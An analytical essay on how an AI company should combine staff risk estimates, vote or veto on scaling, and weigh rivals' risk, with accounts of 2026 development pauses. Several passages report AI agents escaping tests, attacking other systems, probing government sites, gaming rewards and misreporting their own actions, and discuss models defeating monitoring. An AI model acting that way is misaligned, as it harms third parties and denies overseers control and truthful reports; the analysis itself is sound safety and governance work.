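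### Five people with the same evidence

When people agree, averaging their estimates can understate how sure the group should be. Dietrich and List describe a panel of climate experts who each reach a probability of 90% from separate private evidence. The group should then be more than 90% sure, because it knows more than any member does.

The effect can be very large for small risks. Suppose everyone at A would have put the risk at 0.1% before looking at any evidence, and five people then study five unrelated sets of evidence and each arrive at 1%. Each set of evidence multiplies the odds of catastrophe by about ten, so together they multiply the odds by about 100,000 and raise the risk from 0.1% to 99%. The median, mean and geometric mean of the five estimates would all be 1%.

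If the five had read the same test results, however, A would have only one reason for worry, which it had heard five times. *Tell Me Why* (2025) includes a formula for the cases in between. With *n* people whose evidence has a correlation of *ρ*, each person's evidence gets a weight of

1 / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

so five people count as 5 / (1 + 4*ρ*) independent ones.

| Correlation | Five people count as | A's risk if all five say 1% |
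|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 99% |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 4.5% |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.5% |
| 1 | 1 | 1% |

A's staff work in one building, run the same tests and read each other's reports, so their estimates are probably highly correlated. That also makes agreement less reassuring. If all five put the risk at 0.01%, A would have little more evidence than a single estimate provides.

Multiplying evidence in this way is also risky because the result depends heavily on the starting point. If A treated its five actual estimates as independent, it would get a risk of 93% if it started from 0.1%, but 0.13% if it started from 1%. A shouldn't use this rule unless it knows what its staff believed beforehand and which evidence each of them added.

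### Why A can't average its capability and safety teams

A's capability team forecasts what the new model will be able to do, and the safety team's estimate depends on that forecast. Suppose the capability team sees a 25% chance that the model will be able to defeat A's monitoring, and the safety team sees a 4% chance of irreversible loss of control if it can. The average of the two, 14.5%, isn't the probability of anything. They are links in a chain, so A has to multiply them. Splitting the safety team's figure into a 5% chance of a hidden flaw and an 80% chance that a flawed and capable model escapes gives

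P(loss of control) = P(able) × P(flawed, if able) × P(escapes, if able and flawed)

= 25% × 5% × 80% = 1%

If the capability team is wrong and the first probability should be 75%, the risk is 3%, even though the safety team has made no mistake. The same error may also make later estimates in the chain too low, because a model that is more capable than its developers forecast may be more capable than their safeguards were designed to handle. If the chance of escape also rises to 95%, the risk is 3.6%.

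Writing out the chain shows A where its staff disagree. Anyone who accepted the 4% would have to put the total risk at 4% or less, even if they were certain the model could defeat the monitoring. The two who said 5% and 20% must therefore also be more worried about flaws or safeguards, so a better capability forecast wouldn't settle the argument.

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe the general method behind SaferAI's models of cyberattacks, and they intend the method to cover loss of control too. They warn that simple ways of combining several claims often rest on an unjustified assumption that the claims are independent.

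Surveys suggest that the capability link matters a great deal. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict important events, runs a regular survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In May and June 2026 it asked for the probability that AI would cause the death of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert's answer depended heavily on how fast AI improves before 2030:

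| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Forecasters have a poor record on the speed of AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people made predictions about threats to humanity. Some were experts on those threats, and others were "superforecasters", generalists who had predicted short-term events unusually well. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%,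 and experts had given them 24.6%.

If A's capability team makes the same kind of mistake, even a sound safety team will report a risk that is too low. The safety team should therefore give estimates for several levels of capability, so that A can update the total as soon as the capability forecast changes.

### A committee that contradicts itself

Suppose A's directors ask three people whether to stop. All three agree that A should stop if the model could escape its monitoring and the remaining safeguards would then fail.

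| | The model could do it | The safeguards would fail | A should stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Member 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Member 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The committee is inconsistent even though each member is consistent, because it accepts both reasons for stopping and votes to go ahead. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, call this the discursive dilemma. They proved that no procedure, majority voting or any other, can guarantee a complete and consistent set of group judgements on connected questions like these if it accepts every consistent combination of individual views and treats all members alike and all questions alike.

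A committee therefore has to give up one of these conditions. It can let one person decide, or talk until the members' views line up better, though discussion may not achieve this. It can also give some questions priority, for example by voting only on the two premises and accepting whatever follows from them, in which case A would stop.

Voting on premises makes it easier for outsiders to check the committee's reasons, but it isn't always the cautious choice. Anthropic's risk report lists eight pathways to catastrophe, any one of which would be enough to cause it. Suppose each of A's three members believes a different pathway is open. No pathway then gets more than one of the three votes, so voting on premises leads the committee to conclude the model is safe, even though all three members think A should stop.

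The same problem arises when members give probabilities. Suppose a "yes" in the table means 90% and a "no" means 10%, and each member multiplies the two. Members 1 and 2 get a risk of 9%, and member 3 gets 81%, so the median risk is 9%. But the median for each premise is 90%, and multiplying those medians gives 81%. With means, the gap is smaller: 33% if the company averages the members' final risks, and 40% if it averages each premise first. A company that reports a median should say whether it took the median of the final risks or of each premise, and a large difference between the two results is worth reporting to the directors.

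### How little people persuade each other

The 2022 tournament tested whether discussion would bring the estimates together, and paid participants to persuade others as well as to be accurate. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that the experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI in the long run, and that four months of discussion didn't materially move either side. They think the participants may have been looking for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, since they wouldn't soon be embarrassed by a wrong forecast about the distant future. People who were very worried about AI also overestimated how worried others were.

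The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a later project with a smaller group of 22 people, some concerned about AI and some sceptical, who looked for the questions that best explained their disagreement. Again, neither side changed its forecasts much. Their forecasts of existential catastrophe differed by about 20 percentage points, and the institute expected that learning the answer to one of the best short-term questions would narrow that gap by about one point. The two groups were closer on whether AI would do severe harm of some kind within a thousand years. The sceptics put the probability at 30% and the concerned group at 40%, which suggests that they disagreed a good deal about how soon AI might do harm and what form the harm would take.

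So A can't count on its staff agreeing after another month of meetings. It could still use the meetings to find out which test results would change people's minds, then run those tests.

Larger surveys haven't produced agreement either. Early results in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* showed that experts disagreed widely about the speed and scale of AI's effects. The institute also had to correct how it presented one question, which had asked people to predict a later judgement by others rather than the outcome itself. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) describes a late-2025 study in which 272 experts assessed 24 risks over three rounds. It used the Delphi method, in which participants see how the group answered and then answer again. The experts judged each risk more than 5% likely to cause a catastrophe, even with practical safeguards.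 That is far above the LEAP experts' 1% by 2030 with rapid progress, but the 24 risks included inequality and environmental harm, so the two groups probably had different kinds of catastrophe in mind.

The tournament did give some support to the rule A's team used. By the time of the institute's review, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, and the participants' median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. This shows that pooling helps, but not that the median beats other ways of pooling. Two readers give weaker evidence for that in the comments on *Average probabilities, not log odds*, where they report that medians and geometric means did better than arithmetic means on Metaculus, a forecasting website.

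### When the most optimistic company decides

A can choose a rule for combining its staff's estimates, but separate companies have no such rule unless they agree on one. Suppose five companies could each build the same dangerous model, and their chief executives hold the same five estimates as A's staff. Each would build it only if they thought the risk was below 0.05%. Four hold back, but the one who believes the risk is 0.01% builds the model, so the lowest estimate determines the outcome for everyone.

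Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that when each member of a group can act alone, a harmful action becomes more likely as the group grows, even if everyone is honest and cares only about the common good. In their model, each actor's estimate of an action's value is the true value plus a random error. If the action is harmful and the typical error is as large as the harm, a single actor would go ahead by mistake about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one actor does so is about 50% with four actors and about 58% with five.

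A careful company can correct for this without talking to its rivals. It should ask what it would believe if it were the only one willing to go ahead, since that is when its decision matters most. If A's directors learned that four equally competent companies had looked at the same kind of model and refused, they should doubt their own estimate. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each actor in a group of four should require almost twice the apparent benefit before acting that each actor in a group of two should.

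They also suggest a majority vote among everyone able to act, so that the median estimate decides the outcome instead of the most optimistic one. Even if antitrust law were no obstacle, this would be a doubtful remedy for AI companies. People who think frontier models are too dangerous to build mostly don't run companies that build them, so the voters would be unusually optimistic. Bostrom and colleagues raise this problem and consider giving a vote to everyone affected. Profit also pushes every company's estimate in the same direction, and a vote can't cancel an error that all the voters share.

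The model also simplifies the decision to scale by treating the outcome as the same whether one actor goes ahead or several do. This fits the release of model weights fairly well, since anyone can copy them once they are out, but it fits loss of control less well, because each additional company that runs a dangerous model adds risk.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history doesn't support a rule of deferring to the group. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much progress came from people whose contemporaries disapproved, and they discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers when most others with access presumably thought it wrong. They add that people may remember the successes better than the failures. For A, the historical record is weak evidence because it includes no case of someone defying the group and causing an irreversible global catastrophe.

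### Averaging, voting and a veto

Inside the company, A could average its five staff members' estimates, let them vote, or allow the safety team to veto the decision. With a limit of 2%, a vote approves scaling by three to two, but scaling is blocked if each member has a veto.

Averages are the easiest to manipulate. In a team of five, anyone who says 10% or more pushes the arithmetic mean to at least 2%, whatever the others say. The geometric mean is easier to push down. If the most optimistic employee said one in a trillion, the pooled risk would fall from 0.66% to 0.017%. Honest estimates can also distort the result, because people are bad at telling one in ten thousand from one in a million.

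A vote limits any one person's influence but counts a slight worry and a grave one equally. If each person has a veto, the most pessimistic one decides. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the reverse of the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic person decides because anyone can act alone, and give the vetoes of the UN Security Council's permanent members as an example.

How often each error occurs depends on how accurately the staff can tell dangerous models from safe ones. Suppose each of the five would object to a dangerous model 60% of the time and to a safe one 10% of the time, independently of the others.

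| Objections needed to stop | Dangerous models stopped | Safe models stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One | 99% | 41% |
| Two | 91% | 8% |
| Three (a majority) | 68% | 0.9% |
| Five | 8% | 0.001% |

Letting any member veto scaling would delay many safe models, but that may be worth accepting when a model could cause a catastrophe. Suppose one model in a hundred would cause a catastrophe costing $8,000 trillion unless it was stopped, and each needless six-month delay costs the world $5 trillion. Compared with a majority vote, giving every member a veto saves an expected $25 trillion per model and costs $2 trillion in extra delays. For a model whose worst plausible failure costs $50 billion, the delays would cost far more than the veto saved.

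The table assumes independent judgements, but A's staff share most of their evidence. If they all noticed the same things, every row would show 60% and 10%, and changing the number of objections required would make no difference. A would gain more from adding one outsider with different evidence than from changing the voting rule.

A veto also changes people's behaviour. Managers may avoid appointing anyone likely to use it, and a person who knows that an objection will cost $10 billion may hesitate to object. Requiring two objections would spread that pressure and still stop 91% of the dangerous models in the table. A veto could also expire after a fixed time unless the objectors renewed it with written reasons, which would shorten the delay caused by a mistaken one. These measures only help if the company's formal decision rights prevent the chief executive from ignoring the veto.

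### Finding out which rule works

A could test the rules on smaller events, as long as it records each person's estimate before they talk and chooses the scoring method in advance. Counting correct yes-or-no predictions wouldn't be enough, because different probabilities can count as the same prediction. In an example from Tammet and colleagues, two people estimate 30% and 80%. The mean is 55%, the geometric mean of the odds is 57% and multiplying the odds gives 63%, all of which count as "yes". Tammet and colleagues recommend measures that also depend on how confident a forecast was, such as the logarithmic score, which heavily penalises giving a tiny probability to something that then happens.

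Suppose A's staff forecast 500 possible minor incidents, such as a model getting around one layer of containment in a test, and their estimates for each one are spread as they were for the catastrophe. The median implies about 5 incidents, the geometric mean about 3 and the arithmetic mean about 26. If 24 happened, A would have good reason to switch to the arithmetic mean. A would need several thousand forecasts to tell whether the median or the geometric mean was more accurate.

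A rule that works for small incidents may not work for catastrophes. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, warn that feedback on forecasts of catastrophe comes slowly and that good short-term substitutes are hard to find. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on short-term questions was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of long-term risks. A's test could therefore show which rule best handles its staff's usual errors, but not which staff members are right about the catastrophe.

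To compare votes with vetoes, A would need a record of what happened after it overruled an objection. It would also have to rerun under stronger containment some of the tests that objections had stopped, to learn whether the objectors were right. If stopping a test costs $10 million and could prevent a $1 billion incident, A should listen to a lone objector as long as lone objectors are right more than 1% of the time.

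## Whether one company's restraint lowers the total risk

Company A can cut its own risk from 1% to 0.4% by waiting six months, but the world also has to survive Company B's model. If the two risks are again independent, the totals are:

- A scales now and B follows: 1 − (0.99 × 0.98) = 2.98%
- A waits and B doesn't: 1 − (0.996 × 0.98) = 2.39%
- both wait: 1 − (0.996 × 0.992) = 1.20%

So A's waiting lowers the total by 0.59 percentage points even if B ignores it. This assumes that B's risk is 2% whatever A does, which people who want A to stay in front would deny. They think A's lead makes B safer. If B's risk fell to *b* because A scaled now, scaling would be at least as safe as waiting when

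1 − 0.99 × (1 − *b*) ≤ 2.39%

which means that *b* can be at most 1.41%. A's lead would have to remove about 30% of B's risk. That is easier than offsetting the whole of A's own risk, because A still poses some risk if it waits.

Going first is even easier to justify if it makes many rivals safer. With five rivals at 2% risk each, A would only need to bring each of them down to 1.88%, so even a modest safety technique could be enough if every rival copied it. But a small increase in each rival's risk would also add up.

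### How A's lead could change B's risk

A could publish safety methods for B to adopt. This is a reason to scale now only if scaling would reveal methods that A couldn't find while it waited, and it probably would. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a model built for long tasks exposed failures that the company's earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access. If A learned something similar from its new model, B would have up to four months to use it.

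The chance to influence the law is a weaker reason to hurry. Lawmakers may listen more closely to the company with the best model, but a law that takes effect after B has scaled does nothing about B's model.

A could also use its model for defence. Amodei expects well-made AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against carelessly built ones. This would reduce B's risk only if A protected computers other than its own. Constantin reports that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Those fixes are useful, but they don't make OpenAI's or Google's models easier to contain.

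A's lead could also make B more dangerous, because B would learn from A's new model what is possible and B's directors would have a reason to skip tests. If this raised B's risk to 2.5%, the total risk after A scaled would be 3.48%, and waiting would lower it by 1.08 percentage points, nearly twice the earlier reduction.

Waiting can also increase the risk from a competitor. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* quotes Nick Moës, director of the policy group The Future Society, as warning that OpenAI risks being "replaced by Anthropic" if it slows down alone. Customers and staff who left A might help B go faster. If B's risk rose from 2% to 2.59% as a result, the increase would cancel out the risk reduction from A's six-month wait.

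Company A could avoid much of this problem by waiting for less time. If its risk falls at a steady rate, three months of safety work would bring A's risk to 0.63% and the total to 2.62%. A would get about 60% of the benefit of the full wait and still finish a month before B. Amodei says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a real company might have only weeks for this safety work.

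### If only the first model matters

Some people expect the first sufficiently powerful AI to settle what happens next, perhaps because its developer could use it to stop or contain every later one. The second company's risk then disappears, and the comparison looks quite different:

| | Total risk if both models matter | Total risk if only the first matters |
|---|---|---|
| A scales now, B follows | 2.98% | 1% |
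| A waits, B doesn't | 2.39% | 2% |
| Both wait | 1.20% | 0.4% |

If whichever model comes first makes the other harmless, A doubles the total risk by waiting alone, because B's model then comes first. A's directors would prefer scaling now if they thought there was more than about a 37% chance that the first model would make the other harmless.

A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) supposed that things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic moves quickly and 60% if somebody else does, and concluded that stopping alone would be a bad bet. This is right if only one of them builds the decisive AI, which is easy to assume without noticing. If both build one and both have to go well, the chance is 80% × 60%, or 48%, and Anthropic would raise it to 60% by stopping.

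For A, 37% seems high. A would have four months to make B's model harmless, and it isn't clear how A could do that without taking control of B's computers. Someone who expects AI to improve itself extremely fast could reasonably disagree.

### The race to the precipice

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built the best-known model of such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and only the winner's AI matters. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. That team's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

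How much safety a team gives up depends on how much it minds losing, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity (*e*). A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins as long as the AI is safe, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Take the case where capability also ranges from 0 to 1, so that skill and caution matter equally. If *n* teams know nobody's capability, including their own, each chooses *s* = 1/(*ne*). If everyone's capability is public, the leading team chooses its lead divided by *e*. (In both cases, *s* can't exceed 1.) The leader can't be more careful than that, because the second team would then find it worthwhile to cut its own precautions and overtake. These formulas give the following average chances of disaster:

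| | No team knows any capability | All teams know every capability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, more teams and more enmity between them make the race more dangerous. The danger also rises when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities, which the researchers found surprising. Cutting a precaution only slightly improves the chance of winning for a team that doesn't know where it stands, but a team that knows it is just behind can see that one small cut would win the race.

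In the model, a leader that is more careful than its own interests suggest can either raise or lower the chance of disaster. With public capabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4 and wins, and the chance of disaster is 60%. If it insists on 0.5, a less careful rival overtakes it with a level just under 0.3, and the chance rises to 70%. If the leader insists on 0.7, the rival can be more careful and still win, with a level just under 0.5, and the chance falls to 50%.

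B could respond to A in the same way. If A publicly committed to six months, B could work on safety for almost two extra months and still finish first. This would lower B's risk to 1.47%, and the total risk would be 1.87% instead of 2.39%. But B would give up two months of sales, and the race model doesn't include any reward for finishing earlier than necessary.

### Newer models and their assumptions

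In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman model a race between states to build superintelligence and question whether winning it is worth much. They argue that the beliefs that motivate such a race also imply that it is extremely dangerous. If superintelligence would give its owner decisive power, a race towards it makes both war and loss of control more likely. They conclude that the states face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back if it were confident that the other would too.

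Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) treats the companies' choice as a prisoner's dilemma instead, in which A's restraint can't persuade B. In a trust dilemma, visible restraint by A might be enough to reassure B. If B had a 50% chance of following A's example, the expected total risk after A decided to wait would be 1.79%. The right description depends on whether B's directors fear losing control more than losing sales, and two companies in the same race could differ on that.

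Estimates of how much ground a company loses through restraint also vary from model to model. If A alone adopted the 60-day wait that Gould and Bostock tested, and lost the four months they calculated, it would lose its entire lead over B. Anthropic's shorter wait would set A back 37 days, leaving it still ahead.

All these results depend on whether a model that arrives late still poses a risk and whether a rival changes its behaviour in response. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, every precaution also slows a developer down and brings no benefit until the race ends, which is too pessimistic for some safety work. Customers don't want an agent that misreports what it has done, so making it honest can also improve the product.

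### What OpenAI stopped in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test and attacked another company's systems. This incident and similar ones led to several of the year's pauses. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet, then resumed this work in stages. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

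When OpenAI published the post on August 18, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. So was a significant amount of work with Astra, the model that might have reached OpenAI's critical threshold for hacking. But by early September, Outlook Business was reporting that OpenAI had introduced GPT-6 Astra, about a month after announcing the restrictions.

OpenAI says the new security was very expensive and caused long delays, but it gives few figures. It estimates that monitoring a model's activity takes about 20% as much computing power as the activity itself. Experts told Fortune (2026) that investigating the attack probably used between $4 million and $15 million of computing power. These sums are small for a frontier company, and the lost research time probably cost more.

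OpenAI paused training of its latest models again on September 25, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company promised to resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again in future. OpenAI set a condition instead of a date, as a company should if it wants the pause to accomplish something, but it also decides when the condition is met.

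Three days later, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks alone. It was also less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and would push ahead without asking permission. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) calls the decision a delay, but Zeff reports that OpenAI cancelled the planned October release and moved its efforts to later models, which it expected to be more capable.

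If Zeff is right, OpenAI gave up a product but may not have slowed its scaling. Refusing to release the model protected customers, but the risk of losing control of it inside OpenAI would fall only if the company also restricted its own use of the model or made the successor safer. Andrea Baronchelli, a complexity scientist quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, supported the decision but noted that the public information didn't show how likely this model was to cause harm. So nobody outside the company can say how much risk the cancellation removed.

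### What Anthropic stopped

Anthropic had started to hold back before the July incidents. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how Anthropic threw away three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview in February, after the model had begun to game its rewards. In April it froze all changes to its reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, for about a month. It found problems in more than 10% of them. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and stopped developing most new product features.

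After the incidents, Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks while it built a system to block escape attempts. By August 31, most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some environments remained paused pending a manual review or a better version of that system. The company also paused outside parties' hacking tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own tests.

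An experiment by Anthropic gives some reason to think that A would lower its own risk if it used its six months to clean up its training. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. The same model before that training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did nothing as severe. The experiment doesn't show how much A's risk would fall, and Anthropic's own cleanup in the spring didn't prevent the incidents it reported in July.

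The pretraining delay of at least six weeks, announced on November 30, is a better test of restraint because Amodei says no incident prompted it. At the rate in the worked example, a six-week delay would lower A's risk from 1% to 0.81% and the total risk to 2.79%. A would still be well ahead of B.

The delay was a real sacrifice. Constantin reports that the staff moving to safety work included several of Anthropic's most senior capabilities leads. But Anthropic could afford it unusually well, having raised $81 billion in its share sale less than two weeks earlier, according to Ortutay. Another reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Somebody replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick. Outsiders can't check this without seeing the schedule from before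 the decision.

Anthropic took another step that bears more directly on loss of control. Johnson quotes Amodei as saying that the company delayed full internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Amodei did not say how long the delay lasted or what it cost.

Model 2 hardly belongs among the withheld models of 2026, though it is often counted there. Anthropic disclosed the model in August, when it appeared to be stronger than Mythos 5, and said it had no plans to release it. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, the company described it as one of many exploratory models that it never intends to release. Staff were using it heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. Anthropic therefore stopped nothing, and it could use the model to speed up its own research while its customers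 and rivals had no access. If A did the same, nearly all the risk from internal use would remain, so nobody should count this as waiting.

### Whether rivals slowed down too

Anthropic had probably begun its pause before OpenAI announced one in August, or at about the same time, so it probably wasn't copying OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI made its announcement days after Anthropic had insisted that it didn't need to slow down. Anthropic disclosed its own pause within two weeks of that announcement, but by then the pause had lasted several weeks and was mostly over.

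Both companies had to consider their staff as well as their own accidents. Nolan reports that more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed the letter calling for a way to slow frontier development. Some people in the industry attributed both pauses to the letter.

There is better evidence that companies respond to one another's disclosures. Anthropic says that OpenAI's account of its July incident prompted the investigation in which Anthropic found its own incidents. The account also persuaded Anthropic to isolate its test environments more securely, and Anthropic later used the published details in simulations. In the race model, knowing a rival's capabilities makes everyone less careful, but in this case knowing how a rival's safeguards failed made Anthropic more careful. A could tell B about such failures while waiting to scale, so this is a weak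 argument for scaling now.

The response to the later steps is harder to interpret. Anthropic's pretraining delay came about two months after OpenAI's second pause, too long a gap to treat the delay as a reply to the pause. On the day Anthropic announced the delay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published an essay with similar concerns. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that they proposed shared safety standards and limits on superintelligence. These proposals support a joint slowdown, which is a much smaller sacrifice for OpenAI than matching Anthropic's six-week delay on its own.

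The day before Anthropic's announcement, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models, as Constantin notes. This shows that a strong rival was moving quickly when Anthropic stopped, but DeepMind's progress can't have been a reaction to the delay.

It is also hard to tell whether any company gained ground during a rival's pause. Frontier companies release models weeks or months apart, so the effect of a two-week pause in one kind of training can be hard to distinguish from ordinary differences in schedule. Anthropic may have gained on OpenAI in August by continuing to use Model 2, or it may have lost as much time because of the environments it paused.

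This evidence comes from a handful of decisions at two companies over less than a year. The companies supplied most of the facts, chose which pauses to disclose and had good reasons to want to look careful to regulators and investors. Nobody knows what either would have done if the other had not slowed down. The pauses were also far shorter than A's six months, so they provide little evidence about a delay long enough for a company to lose its lead.

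### Observations that would settle the matter

Anthropic's current delay offers a chance to gather better evidence on whether one company's restraint influences its competitors. Evaluators working inside OpenAI and Google DeepMind could look up when each company had planned, before November 30, to start its next large training run, and compare that with when it actually starts. If both keep to their schedules, Anthropic's restraint probably lowered its own risk without affecting theirs. If they start later, and no incident of their own explains it, the case for leading by example becomes much stronger. If they start earlier, that would suggest they saw Anthropic's delay as a chance to get ahead.

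The same evaluators could check whether a launch makes rivals rush by recording how many days of testing each company plans for a model and how many it keeps after a competitor releases a better one. They could also record how soon rivals adopt a published safety method, and whether they adopt it sooner when it comes from the leading company. If a method spreads just as fast from a company that is six months behind, A can wait without losing this influence.

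Testing the claim that a lead removes 30% of a rival's risk requires a measurable substitute for that risk, and the nearest is the number of times the rival's models get past their safeguards. If that number fell from 20 to 14, over the same amount of use and with the same monitoring, the drop could easily be chance. A drop from 200 to 140 would be hard to dismiss as chance, but someone would still have to show that the lead caused it.

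Companies can more easily observe whether only the first model matters, at least for current models. If rivals repeatedly match each new capability within a few months, before the first company to have it has done anything to make the rivals' versions safer, A should expect to face B's risk as well as its own.

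## Who decides inside a company, and how past decisions went

At Company A, the safety team reports its 1% risk estimate to someone more senior, who also has to consider the $10 billion and who decides whether to scale. How much the estimate affects the decision depends on who that person is and whether anyone can overrule them.

### From the estimate to the decision

The table compares the steps in Anthropic's policy of July 2026, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025.

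| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who advises | Staff experts, who draft the risk report | Safety Advisory Group | Staff, who draft a response plan |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate | Internal councils, such as the AGI Safety Council |
| Who else can say no | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, if the case relies heavily on marginal risk | Board, which can reverse a decision | Not specified |
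| What outsiders learn | Redacted risk report every three to six months | Test results and reasoning for major releases | Authorities may hear of serious risks that remain |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is an employee who oversees the company's scaling policy and approves decisions about developing and releasing models. The policy has no rule for resolving a disagreement between this officer and the chief executive. Anthropic has also given a trust, a small group of people with no financial stake in the company, the power to choose a majority of its directors. In most cases the executives decide first and tell the board and the trust afterwards.

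If A followed this procedure, its chief executive could call a 1% risk acceptable without asking the trust, but would need the trust's approval to argue that 1% is tolerable because B's risk is 2%. The chief executive would therefore have a reason to avoid the second argument even when it is their real reason. Requiring the trust's approval whenever the absolute risk exceeds a stated level would remove that incentive.

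Outsiders usually see Anthropic's reasoning too late to affect the decision. If the company finds that a model it uses internally poses much greater risks than earlier ones, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. Anthropic must get an outside review when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that a reasonable researcher would need. The reviewers cannot have a financial interest in the company, and the trust must approve them. But they get the report at about the same time as the board and have a month to comment. Within the company, at least 200 employees see the full report, whereas until July everyone with ordinary clearance saw it.

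OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has limited power. The company's leaders appoint its members for one-year terms and choose its chair, who makes any final decisions for the group. The leaders can also act without consulting the group, which can't "filibuster". OpenAI's framework for Californian and European law adds a useful requirement that the company record why it accepts the remaining risk and what could make that justification fail. The company may ask outside experts for an opinion but doesn't have to.

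On September 28, 2026, OpenAI published stricter guidelines for reinforcement learning. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier run continues. A Chinese news report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the procedure. Someone outside the group that wrote the safety argument looks for flaws in it, assesses the risk separately, and writes a dissent report. The training team has to answer the report. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. If nobody responds to a high-priority safety alert in time, training stops automatically.

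This would help A because the employee who put the risk at 20% could write the dissent report, and the leaders would then see that estimate as well as the median. But OpenAI is still introducing the guidelines, and the people with vetoes all work for the company. They may be reluctant to use their vetoes if the chief executive can dismiss them.

OpenAI has also been rewriting its rules while applying them. In its 2025 framework, it promised to halt development of any model with Critical capabilities until it had specified adequate safeguards, and it expected to update the framework before a model reached that level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on August 18 that the company was still working on the update. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The safeguards may have been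 adequate, but OpenAI's executives were deciding what counted as adequate while a valuable model was waiting, which is what setting a threshold in advance is supposed to prevent.

According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains.

### Who owns shares

Most of the people who make these decisions own part of the company or are paid partly in shares. Suppose A's chief executive owns 2% of the company. Scaling now leaves A's owners $4 billion better off in expectation, so the chief executive's expected gain is $80 million, while a trustee without shares gains nothing.

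Even people without shares can feel pressure to scale a model, because they want to win, to keep their staff, or to see a project finished. Sam Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI, yet the company raced as hard as any of its rivals.

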